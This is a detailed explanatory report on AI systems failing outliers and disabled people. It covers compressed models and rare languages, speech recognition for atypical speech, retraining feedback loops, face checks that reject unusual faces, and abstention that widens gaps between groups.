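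Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy by less than one point but significantly changed accuracy relative to that average in 170 categories. Some of these categories gained, but the losses were larger than the gains. Removing 90% of the weights lowered the average by four points, so a developer would have had some warning.

The smallest numbers in the table probably mean very little. Hooker and colleagues' test flags a category by chance 5% of the time, so it would flag about 50 of 1,000 categories even if compression had no effect. Quantisation to 16 bits left accuracy almost unchanged, yet 2,019 images were still counted as affected, which suggests that many of them are borderline cases on which networks easily disagree.

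Pruning often changes the answer on ambiguous photographs, as well as on rare ones. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images. Of the images that pruning affected, 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the rest, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the rest. Hooker and colleagues also report that among the CelebA photographs, the affected images disproportionately showed uncommon attributes.

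Pruning also made networks more sensitive to changes in the images. Networks with 90% of their weights removed were 40% less accurate, in relative terms, than unpruned networks on images with one type of artificial noise. For changes in brightness, the difference was 8%.

### Compressed language models and less common languages

Most language models learn from far more English than Swahili or Kannada, so languages that are rarer in the training data are a natural place to look for the same effect. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) and *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025) pruned language models and tested them on questions in several languages. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) measured the quality of translations into English after quantisation. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model is worse at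 predicting a text.

| Source | Model and compression | Loss in a common language | Loss in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Benchmark Illusion* | Qwen3-8B, half the weights removed | English: 1.1 points of accuracy | Swahili: 21.3 points |
| *Towards Inclusive NLP* | BLOOMZ-7.1B, 40% removed | English: 3.1% of accuracy | Kannada: 7.9% |
| *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* | Llama-3.1-8B, 4 bits | French: 0.3 points of quality | Malayalam: 9.7 points |
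| *Language-Conditional Dequantization* | Qwen2.5-3B, 3 bits | English: perplexity × 1.35 | Arabic: perplexity × 4.37 |

The damage depends heavily on how much the model is compressed. *Towards Inclusive NLP* found that quantisation to 8 bits changed accuracy by less than 0.3%, even for languages with little data.

Rarity in the training data explains only part of the pattern. Perplexity also more than tripled for Korean and Japanese, neither of which is obscure, while for French and Spanish it rose only a little more than for English. Script and similarity to English therefore seem to matter too. The sample text may be another cause, because *Language-Conditional Dequantization* used English to calibrate the compression. Its proposed language-specific correction undid 70–83% of the damage for Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean.

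Studies disagree about which languages lose most when a model is compressed. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), the model Qwen 3.5 4B lost 3.6% in Chinese, one of its two main languages, but nothing in English. *UniComp* (2026) found that compression harmed performance in other languages more than in English, but found no consistent extra loss for languages with little data. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports no disproportionate harm to other languages from a method that uses a sample text to decide which weights to store more precisely. A company that compresses a model for users in many languages would have to test it in each one, since neither the English score nor the amount of training data reliably predicts the loss.

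### Outliers who share only their distance from the average

Testers can list languages by name, but Treviranus argues that many people whom automated systems serve badly don't belong to any group that could be listed. She pictures human needs as a starburst, with about 80% close together in the middle fifth of the space and the other 20% scattered far apart over the rest. She says predictions are accurate in the middle, inaccurate further out and wrong at the edge, and that the only thing people with disabilities have in common in the data is their distance from the average. Tests for bias usually compare one defined group with another, so they miss people who differ from the majority in ways that hardly anyone shares. University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average* makes the same case and adds that systems for certifying ethical AI dismiss harms to outliers as statistically insignificant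 or anecdotal.

Comparing average results between groups can miss wheelchair users who move backwards. Suppose a car responds correctly to 98.5% of pedestrians on foot. Among 1,000 wheelchair users, it responds correctly to 99% of the 995 who move forward and to none of the 5 who move backwards. Its overall rate for wheelchair users is also 98.5%, so the comparison finds no gap, even though the car fails all five people who move backwards. An auditor who tested a random 200 of the wheelchair users would have about a one in three chance of including none of those five.

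In *Outlier bias*, Deitz uses the title phrase for this sort of error. It means the harm caused by a system's inability to handle exceptions and context, whereas "bias" usually means systematic error. Deitz used machine learning to locate curb ramps in nine urban areas of the United States. The best model was 88% accurate overall, but its accuracy varied between places in partly unpredictable ways. Deitz proposes that people examine such errors one by one and describe them in detail, which is slow and subjective. A radiologist used a similar process to discover that a classifier was missing collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains.

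Treviranus is right that standard comparisons can miss isolated people, but she goes too far in suggesting that outliers share nothing else. Wheelchair users all use a wheelchair, which a camera can record and an auditor can label. Moura cites research in which pedestrian detectors were less precise for people with darker skin, a gap that researchers could find only by comparing groups. Training methods that account for known groups can then reduce such gaps. Treviranus's starburst also depicts needs that she collected, and neither of her accounts of it includes the data. The boundary of its centre depends on how many needs one counts. If people varied independently in 20 respects, and 80% of them were typical in each, only about 1% would be typical in all 20.

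### Training with fewer typical cases

As a remedy, Treviranus proposes an experiment she calls the "lawnmower of justice". It cuts off the top of the bell curve by removing many typical cases from the training data, so that the rare cases at the edges have more influence on the model.

Laplace's rule shows how removing common cases could change the model's estimates. Suppose the data contain 998 wheelchairs that moved forward and 2 that moved backwards. The estimated chance of backward movement is (2 + 1)/(1,000 + 2), or 0.3%. If the developers keep only 8 of the forward movers, it rises to (2 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 25%. The car will be much more careful around people like Treviranus's friend, but it will also stop needlessly for many others. If nobody in the original data moved backwards, cutting the forward movers from 998 to 8 raises the estimate from 0.1% to 10%, which makes the model less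 confident but gives it no information about how such people move.

Some indirect evidence suggests that typical examples are less valuable than unusual ones. Feldman and Zhang found that removing the most memorised third of ImageNet's training images lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by 2.6. However, the random images were mostly typical, and losing them still did considerable harm. A developer who keeps all the unusual examples will also keep the mislabelled ones, which Feldman's argument suggests are hard to tell apart from useful rare cases.

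Treviranus calls the lawnmower a very early model. She says that systems that value the edge adapt better to change and detect risks, but gives no measurements. In 2017 she announced a competition in which universities and colleges would use secret tests to compare how well machine learning systems handled unusual scenarios. Public results from tests like these would be much stronger evidence than the story of the 2015 test.

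### Detecting pedestrians with mobility aids

Writers on disability and driverless vehicles often state that the vehicles' software fails to recognise wheelchair users, but they don't always measure how often this happens. Deitz's abstract makes the claim without giving a detection rate. *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility* (Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues, 2026) also makes it, citing a 2019 report by Whittaker and colleagues. The 2026 paper's own experiment tracked the gaze of 1,272 human participants as they viewed scenarios involving autonomous vehicles, and found that they consistently paid less visual attention to people with reduced mobility than to other demographic categories.

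Human attention could affect detectors indirectly. Ibrahimi and colleagues point out that the people who label training images may misclassify mobility aids, and that developers lack measures designed to test how well vehicles detect different ways of moving. But the eye-tracking results can't show how often a detector misses a wheelchair, because a camera system doesn't process a scene as a person does.

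A direct test would compare a detector's miss rates for pedestrians with and without mobility aids at the same distances and in the same light. It would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 10% from one of 5%. That is feasible for wheelchair users as a group but not for people who propel their wheelchairs backwards, whom testers would have to recruit individually or simulate.

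A perfect detection score would not rule out the error Treviranus describes. In her account, the models seem to have recognised a person in a wheelchair but predicted the wrong movement. Only Moura's version includes a failure of detection. To find the error in Treviranus's account, a tester would also have to record where the software expected each person to go and whether the car stopped.

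## Speech recognition for people with atypical speech

Researchers can collect examples of atypical speech more easily than examples of unusual street crossings, because volunteers can record themselves at home. Google and the University of Illinois have each gathered recordings from more than a thousand people with conditions that affect their speech. Recognisers trained on these recordings make far fewer mistakes with atypical speech, but their error rates are still high for people with the most severe speech impairments.

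### Word error rate

To score a speech recogniser, developers compare its output with a correct transcript, called the reference. They count the words it replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I), and divide by the number of words spoken, N:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who asks "how do you spell exercise". One recogniser wrote "how to spell exercise", which replaces "do" and drops "you". That is two errors in five words, a word error rate of 40%. Another wrote "how do you feel exercise", which has only one error (20%) but loses the meaning. On a 100-point measure of preserved meaning, the first transcript scored 90 and the second 42. Such reversals matter for single sentences, but over a whole test the two measures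 ranked recognisers in nearly the same order.

The error rate for stuttered speech depends on which transcript is treated as correct. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) describes a two-second recording that one system transcribed as "and I got it" and another as "and I got I I got it". If the reference is the four words the speaker intended, the longer version has three insertions and an error rate of 75%. If the reference is all seven words the speaker said, including repetitions, the shorter version has three deletions and an error rate of 43%. Most researchers use the intended words, which suits someone dictating a message but not a therapist who wants a record of the stutter.

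### Error rates in recent tests

Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, found that five commercial recognisers had an average word error rate of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white speakers.

Much of the later work concerns *dysarthria*, a group of speech disorders in which a neurological condition, such as cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke, impairs control of the speech muscles. According to Zheng and colleagues, the lowest error rates on dysarthric speech fell by a factor of three between 2008 and 2023, while those on other speech fell by a factor of five, so the relative gap widened.

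*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, September 2025) tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings of people with dysarthria. Such systems usually have word error rates below 5% on typical speech.

| Severity | Speakers | Best service | Worst service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
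| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

These figures are rough because there were only eight speakers, and even among the severe speakers, one had an average error rate of 49% across the services and another had 78%. The trend is still clear, and a larger test supports it. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested several models on 11,218 recordings with severity ratings, and all of them worsened most sharply between severity levels 2 and 3.

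Some of the errors made by OpenAI's GPT-4o came from responding to severely dysarthric English with text in another language. When Alsayegh and Masood told it to transcribe the English speech word for word, its error rate for severe speakers fell from 60.1% to 52.9%. Similar instructions did not consistently help Google's Gemini models.

A single error rate for stuttered speech means little unless the tester states which reference transcript it uses. *What Counts as an Error?* cites earlier findings that recognisers fail more often as stuttering becomes more severe. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, surveyed 70 people, including adults who stutter and speech-language pathologists, and found that research priorities often differ from what these people need.

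### Project Euphonia's personal models

Google's Project Euphonia, introduced in 2019, adapts a recogniser to one person at a time. By August 2021 it had collected over 1,400 hours of speech from 1,330 people, according to *Personalized ASR Models from a Large and Diverse Disordered Speech Dataset* (Tomanek and MacDonald, 2021). Most participants read out a list of 1,500 phrases, such as "Turn on the TV". This made transcription easier, because the researchers already knew what each person meant to say.

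*Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech* (Green, MacDonald and colleagues, 2021) describes personal speech recognition models for about 430 people. For each person, the researchers took a network trained on typical speech and trained it further on that speaker's recordings. They adjusted only the five lowest of the eight layers that process sound, so that the network could learn an unfamiliar pronunciation without overfitting to the few recordings available. The median word error rate was 4.6% for the personal models and 31% for general ones. For severely impaired speakers giving short household commands, the median fell from about 89% with general models to 13% with personal ones. The personal models also made fewer errors, on average, than speech professionals who transcribed the same speakers.

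Half of those speakers still have an error rate above the 13% median. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, Tobin and Tomanek (2021) counted how many of 195 Euphonia participants reached an error rate of 15% or less on household commands. At that rate, Google's voice assistant carries out about 80% of commands correctly. The table leaves out 15 participants whose speech the raters judged typical.

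| Severity | Speakers | No personal training | 50 phrases | 250 phrases | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 69 | 45% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Moderate | 62 | 10% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Severe | 49 | 10% | 27% | 47% | 69% |

Fifty phrases, which contain less than four minutes of speech, were enough for nearly everyone with a mild impairment to reach the target. Severely impaired speakers needed much more, and 31% of them missed the target even with all their recordings, typically about two hours of speech. The target for conversation was looser, at 20%, but 48% of severely impaired speakers missed it.

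These figures probably overstate how well personalised training would work for everyone. All 195 people had recorded more than 1,000 phrases, so the study left out anyone who found that too tiring. Tomanek and MacDonald report that dysarthria caused by cerebral palsy was particularly hard to model. Some people with typical or mildly impaired speech also had surprisingly high error rates, and their recordings tended to be fewer and noisier.

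### Adding rare speech to a general model

A general model that recognises people's atypical speech immediately would spare them from having to record samples first. In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) added about 1,000 hours of Euphonia speech to the roughly 100,000 hours of transcribed speech used to train a large Google recogniser. They tested it on speakers and phrases that were not in the added recordings. Word error rates fell from 10.7% to 7.3% for mildly impaired speakers, from 29.5% to 19.6% for moderately impaired speakers and from 48.1% to 31.3% for severely impaired speakers.

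Error rates on typical speech did not rise, so improving a system for atypical users doesn't always make it worse for typical ones, at least when the model is large enough to learn both kinds of speech. But the balance of the data mattered. When the researchers drew on the Euphonia recordings 100 times more heavily, the error rate for mildly impaired speakers rose to 15.1%, which was higher than with no Euphonia recordings.

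On a set of phrases where both approaches could be compared, the extra data cut the general model's error rate from 28.8% to 17.5%. Personal models reached 11.3%, so the extra data closed about 64% of the gap. However, the personal models used a much smaller and older network, so personalising the large one might widen the gap again.

#### The 2025 and 2026 challenges

Google can't share the Euphonia recordings publicly because of the consent terms. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads the Speech Accessibility Project, with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The project collects speech that other researchers and companies can use if they sign an agreement. For its 2025 challenge, it released about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The final test used only speakers and sentences that did not appear in the training data.

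Twenty-two teams submitted valid systems, and 12 of them had a lower word error rate than the baseline, OpenAI's Whisper-large-v2 recogniser. Speech Accessibility Project (2025) reported that the winners, a team from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, cut the rate from 17.82% to 8.11%. They fine-tuned a public model, split long recordings into sentences and averaged the settings of several versions of the network.

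The project recruited only people with Parkinson's disease for most of the recording period, and they supplied 73% of the training hours. Even so, the five best systems improved more for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerves that control the muscles. Their average error rate was 7.4% for ALS, down from 16.9%, and 10.1% for Parkinson's, down from 17.1%. The final test included too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke for Zheng and colleagues to analyse them separately.

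A second challenge, in 2026, covers a wider range of speech and also tests live transcription. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes an entry trained on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people. On one of the hidden tests, its word error rate was 11.7%, against 21.5% for the official baseline.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a separate model to study which speakers gained most. They grouped 124 new speakers by how poorly Whisper transcribed them, then measured a different recogniser's errors before and after fine-tuning. Using one recogniser for both steps would have biased the comparison, because a speaker can land in the worst group partly through chance errors by that recogniser. The table gives character error rates, which count wrong letters instead of wrong words, on sentences that were not in the training data.

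| Whisper's error rate | Speakers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% |

The worst-served group gained the most from fine-tuning, but almost a third of the characters in its transcripts of new sentences were still wrong. When the test also included sentences used in training, the group's error rate was only 16.4%. Reusing training sentences in a test can therefore make a recogniser's error rate for these speakers look about half as high as it is on new sentences.

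### When badly served users leave

Volunteers supplied the recordings for these projects. Many companies instead retrain their systems on data from current users, and this can make unequal error rates grow. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the loop. People who get poor results are more likely to stop using a system, so they supply less data for the next version, which then serves the remaining members of their group even worse. In each round,

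users next round = users now × share who stay + new users.

Suppose a service starts with 900 users with typical speech and 100 with atypical speech. In each round, 95% of the users with typical speech and 60% of those with atypical speech stay, and nobody joins.

| Round | Typical users | Atypical users | Atypical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 855 | 60 | 6.6% |
| 2 | 812 | 36 | 4.2% |
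| 3 | 772 | 22 | 2.7% |

New users don't necessarily solve the problem. If one newcomer in ten has atypical speech and the same share of each group stays, people with atypical speech eventually make up about 1.4% of users. The example also keeps the smaller group's retention rate fixed at 60%, but in the full loop it would fall as the system got worse for them.

One group can fall behind even if the groups start out equal. For example, a system might have to choose a single number for users who want either −1 or +1, where each user's loss is the distance from the number they want. If the groups are the same size, choosing 0 gives everyone a loss of 1. If 51% want −1, choosing −1 lowers the average loss from 1 to 0.98, but the other 49% now have a loss of 2. More of them leave, so the majority's share grows. Hashimoto and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulation where a classifier began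 with two groups of equal size and similar accuracy for both. In most runs, accuracy for one group was falling rapidly after about 300 rounds of ordinary retraining.

The strength of the loop's effect on real speech recognisers is uncertain. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) cites research suggesting that people who stutter might use speech technology more if it were more accurate, which fits the model's main assumption. But someone who can't use a keyboard may keep using a bad recogniser because the alternatives are worse. Paying volunteers to record speech also weakens the loop, since the data no longer depend on who keeps using a product.

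### Training without group labels

A speech company may not know who has dysarthria or which accents it serves badly, so it may lack the labels that group DRO needs. Hashimoto and colleagues instead apply distributionally robust optimisation to every reweighting of the data within a set distance r:

choose θ so as to minimise the largest value of E[loss(f(x), y)] over all reweightings within distance r.

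The distance is the average of (new weight / old weight − 1)². Doubling the weight of half the cases and ignoring the rest gives a distance of 1. Putting all the weight on a group that makes up 10% of the data gives 9. If the developer sets r high enough for the smallest group that needs protection, the loss under the worst reweighting is at least as high as the loss for any group of that size or larger. Reducing this worst-case loss therefore limits the loss for all these groups, even if nobody has identified them.

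Developers don't have to search through the reweightings. For a suitable threshold η, the problem amounts to minimising the average of

(loss − η)² for cases with a loss above η, and 0 for the others.

If η = 1, a recording with a loss of 0.5 counts for 0, one with a loss of 2 counts for 1, and one with a loss of 3 counts for 4. Training therefore concentrates on the recordings the system handles worst, regardless of who made them. In the simulation, this kept accuracy for both groups at about 80%.

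#### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues also tried the method on a program that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained versions of it on 366,361 tweets, 10% to 90% of them in African-American English and the rest in Standard American English. One thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the two varieties with the program's help, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it.

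The researchers used these answers to simulate the loop. For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction and retention for Standard American English fell only slightly. At these rates, 61% of the original African-American English users would remain after three rounds with robust training, compared with 34% without it.

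This is encouraging but indirect evidence. The workers copied assigned tweets, which may not match how they usually write, and nobody observed real users leaving. Their comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so some of the gain may be specific to autocomplete.

#### Mislabelled and noisy examples

A recording can have a high loss because the speaker is unusual or because its transcript is wrong, and the method gives extra weight in both cases. Suppose 1,000 recordings include 50 of atypical speech, each with a loss of 2, and 20 with wrong transcripts, each with a loss of 5. The others have losses below the threshold of 1. The atypical recordings contribute 50 × 1 = 50 to the total that training is meant to reduce, and the recordings with wrong transcripts contribute 20 × 16 = 320, about 86% of the total.

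Feldman's long-tail argument faces the same problem of telling rare cases from errors. This may be harder with impaired speech, because transcribing it takes skill and some words remain guesses. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noise and deliberately planted examples weaken their method's guarantee, and they leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. They also advise against using their method for high-stakes decisions such as loans, because the cases it protects may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

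### Who pays, and who benefits

Carefully collected recordings reduce transcription errors, and money probably isn't the main obstacle to collecting more of them. Five of the largest technology companies sponsor the Speech Accessibility Project. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, each participant receives $180 in Amazon gift codes for 600 recordings, and a caregiver who helps can receive up to $90. At those rates, payments for the roughly 2,000 people who had sent in recordings by September 2025, including their caregivers, would total at most $540,000, a small sum for the sponsors. This excludes staff and transcription costs.

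Tobin and Tomanek cite an estimate that recording 1,500 phrases for Euphonia took four to seven hours, which is hard for people who also have trouble moving or concentrating. Personal models may need new recordings, since diseases such as ALS gradually change a person's speech. According to *Frequently asked questions*, residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington can't join the Speech Accessibility Project because of state privacy laws. The project plans to recruit people who stutter or are deaf or hard of hearing, but its first challenges focused on five other conditions.

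Some of the technology can run on ordinary devices. *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (2021) reports that training a model on 50 of a speaker's own phrases raised the median success rate for household commands from 40% to 81%. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes a system that trains and runs on the user's own hardware, so the recordings stay private. Nguyen and colleagues' faster live systems ran without a graphics processor, with typical delays of about half a second for both the first word and the final text.

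It is less clear how much the products people already own have improved. All five sponsors of the Speech Accessibility Project have committed to using its data in their products, and the project reports that Microsoft announced accuracy gains of 18% to 60%. Those figures are Microsoft's own, and the range doesn't show whether severely impaired speakers benefited. Alsayegh and Masood's test doesn't show how much the products have improved either, because Google was the only sponsor whose models they included, and they tested its general-purpose Gemini models rather than its voice assistant. An independent test of the sponsors' assistants, repeated each year with new speakers at each level of severity, would show whether the gains are reaching users.

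## Face checks that reject unusual faces

A speech recogniser usually produces some transcript, however bad, but a face check can turn a person away. Employers, banks and border agencies use these checks to confirm that the person in front of a camera is the one shown in an identity document. The checks are meant to stop impostors, but they also reject some genuine users whose faces are unlike most of those the software was trained on.

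### A right-to-work check in London

Caoimhe Reddy, who has Bell's palsy, says that airport e-gates and Face ID, Apple's system for unlocking a phone, have repeatedly failed to recognise her. The British radio station LBC reported this in September 2026, in *‘AI is making me invisible’*. Bell's palsy weakens or paralyses one side of the face. Nerve damage has left Reddy with synkinesis, in which moving one part of the face makes another move involuntarily. Her eyes blink at different rates, and her mouth droops more on some days than others.

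A company recently asked Reddy to scan her passport and submit a picture of herself smiling for a right-to-work check. When she told the company she couldn't complete the process, it replied that the check was very convenient and that she should just take a selfie. She explained that she can smile, but one side of her face doesn't move. She describes her attempts to solve such problems as a loop of emails, phone calls and referrals in which she rarely reaches a person. LBC doesn't report how the check ended. A government spokesperson told the station that anyone who has difficulty with face checks can verify their identity in other ways.

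Reddy's face has changed since her photograph was taken, and faces that move like hers are also rare. A new passport photo might help with the change in her appearance, but it would not help her produce the smile the software requires.

### How often the checks fail

Face Equality International, an alliance of organisations for people with facial differences such as scars, birthmarks and paralysis, asked people how well face technology worked for them. *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024) reports the answers for each kind of technology from those who had used it.

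| Technology | Never works | Works occasionally | Always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 12% | 23% | 27% |
| Bank and other secure apps | 14% | 4% | 21% |
| Unlocking a phone | 8% | 14% | 19% |
| Sorting photos by person | 4% | 11% | 25% |

The remaining respondents said the technology worked "sometimes" or "usually". One was locked out of a bank account until the bank's head office switched off face recognition. Another could not register with an online health service, found no human to help and gave up.

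The survey had only 60 respondents, who chose to take part, and no comparison group. People who have had trouble with face checks are more likely to answer such a survey, and e-gates sometimes reject people with typical faces too. Face Equality International acknowledges these limits. The answers show that some people can't use the checks at all, but not what share of people with facial differences this affects.

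Surveys of the general public don't provide a good comparison either. *How can we verify users are genuine in an online world?*, from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, reports that 25% of consumers feel they regularly experience discrimination from automated face checks. That figure measures perceived discrimination, and some of those consumers may never have failed a check.

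### Finding a face and its features

A typical check finds a face in the picture, compares it with the document photo and tests whether a live person is present. Someone who fails any stage fails the check. If a typical user passes the three stages 99%, 98% and 98% of the time, and the stages are independent, they pass the check 95% of the time. Someone with pass rates of 95%, 85% and 50% passes only 40% of the time.

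Allowing several attempts helps if a check failed because of a blurred picture or bad light, but it does little for someone who can't make the required expression, because they will fail for the same reason each time.

Because face detection comes before comparison, a company that publishes only its comparison errors can miss the people whose faces its software never found. In *Biometrics* (2018), Blanco-Gonzalo, Lunerti and colleagues tested a mobile banking app on disabled people and a control group. On the first visit after enrolment, the software failed to find a face in 16.7% of cases in one disabled group, compared with 2.9% in the control group. The study's comparison error rates excluded these failures, and on that measure the same disabled group did better than the controls, with 11.7% errors against 24%.

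Software usually locates landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the mouth and the edges of the eyelids. In *Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy*, Guarin, Yunusova and colleagues (2019) tested a popular landmark program trained on 11,500 photographs of healthy people. Its average error was 21% larger for ten patients with facial palsy than for ten healthy people. Retraining the program on 1,440 photographs of other patients cut the error for patients by 30% without making the program significantly worse on healthy faces.

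The test had few participants and left out patients with gross facial deformities, for whom the original program might have worked even worse. It also measured only landmark positions, so it can't show how often an identity check would reject these patients. But it suggests that a modest number of the right photographs can repair at least one stage of the process, as Euphonia's recordings did for speech.

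### The match threshold

To compare two photographs, a neural network turns each one into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. The check accepts the person if the similarity score reaches a threshold. Two error rates depend on that threshold:

- The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts.
- The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it rejects.

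Raising the threshold stops more impostors but rejects more genuine users. Developers typically choose the threshold that gives an acceptable false match rate, averaged across all the faces in a large test collection.

*Testing the Performance of Face Recognition for People with Down Syndrome* (Rathgeb, Ibsen and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly that average can describe a small group. The researchers collected 1,058 images of 98 people with Down syndrome from YouTube videos and ran five face recognition programs on them, two of them commercial. All five gave much higher similarity scores to pairs of different people with Down syndrome than to pairs of different people in two standard image collections. The programs apparently counted facial features common among people with Down syndrome as evidence that two images showed the same person.

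For ArcFace, one of the programs, a threshold of 0.25 gave a false match rate of 0.1% on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs. The same rate for people with Down syndrome required a threshold of 0.52. The table shows the approximate effect of each threshold. The two values of exactly 0.1% are measurements. The others are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve with the averages and spreads that Rathgeb and colleagues report.

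| Threshold | False matches, celebrities | False matches, people with Down syndrome | False rejections, celebrity photos | False rejections, controlled photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1% | about 31% | about 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.52 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | about 25% | under 0.1% |

At the lower threshold, someone with Down syndrome would have nearly a one in three chance of passing as another person with Down syndrome. The researchers compared people with Down syndrome only with one another, so the risk from other impostors may be much smaller. The higher threshold would remove this weakness, but it would wrongly reject many users whose snapshots vary. It would reject almost none if everyone's photographs were taken in controlled conditions, so better cameras and lighting can ease the trade-off.

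Rathgeb and colleagues don't expect people with Down syndrome to be falsely rejected more often at the usual thresholds. Their evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because all the pictures of each person came from a single video, whereas a passport photo may be years old when it is checked.

Unusual faces can cause both false matches and false rejections. The software can score different people as similar because they share a condition, or score two pictures of one person as different because a condition has changed their face. *The Effect of Wearing a Mask on Face Recognition Performance* (2020), an early test of masked faces, found that masks moved a commercial program's scores for genuine users clearly towards those of impostors but did not significantly raise its error rates. The program's threshold evidently left enough room for the change.

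### Testing that the person is live

An impostor can try to pass a face check by holding up a photograph or playing a video of someone else. Many checks therefore include a *liveness test*, and some of these tests require the user to blink, smile or turn their head.

Software can detect a blink with the *eye aspect ratio*, the height of the eye's opening divided by its width, which drops towards zero as the eye closes. *Automated analysis of spontaneous eye blinking in patients with acute facial palsy* (Schuhmann, Büchner and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ratio to study patients with disturbed blinking. If a liveness test requires the ratio to fall below a threshold in both eyes, a person who can't close one eyelid will fail however good the camera is.

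In the survey by Face Equality International, people whose condition affects how their face moves seemed to report more bad experiences. The alliance suggests that liveness tests may be one cause, but the sample was too small to confirm the pattern or its cause. One respondent with a job offer that depended on a criminal record check could not upload identification because the apps did not accept the person's face as real.

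It is unclear whether the request for a smile in Reddy's check was a liveness test. If it was, the company could have offered a choice of actions, such as turning the head, which also shows that a person is live but doesn't depend on the facial muscles.

### Recognising an unfamiliar input

A face check that can only accept or reject produces the same result for an impostor and a person with facial paralysis. A third option, referring the case to a person, would separate the two, provided the system can detect when a face falls outside its expected distribution.

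A detector of out-of-distribution inputs scores how unfamiliar each input is and refers those above a threshold for review. The simplest score is higher when the system is less confident. Other scores measure how far an input is from the nearest training examples, or how much several trained networks disagree about it. Since nobody has a complete sample of unfamiliar inputs, developers often set the threshold using familiar ones, for example so that the detector refers 5% of them.

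Suppose 20 of 10,000 users have faces the software can't handle, and a detector refers 80% of those 20 to staff, along with 5% of typical users. It refers 16 users with unusual faces, misses four, and also refers 499 typical users. Only 3% of the users referred have unusual faces, so staff may come to treat referrals as a formality.

The detector may also miss the people it should catch. Hein and colleagues proved that networks can be highly confident about unfamiliar inputs, and other warning signs can fail too. Rathgeb and colleagues ran two programs that rate whether a face image is good enough for recognition. On average, the programs gave images of people with Down syndrome about the same ratings as images of celebrities. An operator who relied on these ratings would have had no warning that false matches were far more likely for people with Down syndrome.

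### When abstention widens the gap between groups

If the detector works reasonably well on average, letting a system abstain when it is unsure raises its average accuracy on the cases it does decide, but does not raise accuracy for every group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) reported this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*.

Researchers trained ordinary classifiers on five datasets with known shortcuts, including Waterbirds and CelebA, and made them abstain on more and more inputs, starting with those they were least confident about. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy for the worst group rose from 65% when the classifier answered every case to 75% when it answered half. Accuracy for the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA,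 worst-group accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more.

To explain this, Jones and colleagues look at the *margin* of each answer. If the system gives its answer a probability p, its confidence is

½ × log(p / (1 − p)),

where log is the natural logarithm. This is 0 at p = 50% and 1 at p = 88%. The margin equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A system that abstains whenever its confidence is below 1 removes every case with a margin between −1 and 1. The cases above 1 remain as correct answers and those below −1 as wrong ones.

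The table shows what happens to three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

| Accuracy if the system always answers | Share of cases it answers after abstaining | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 93% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

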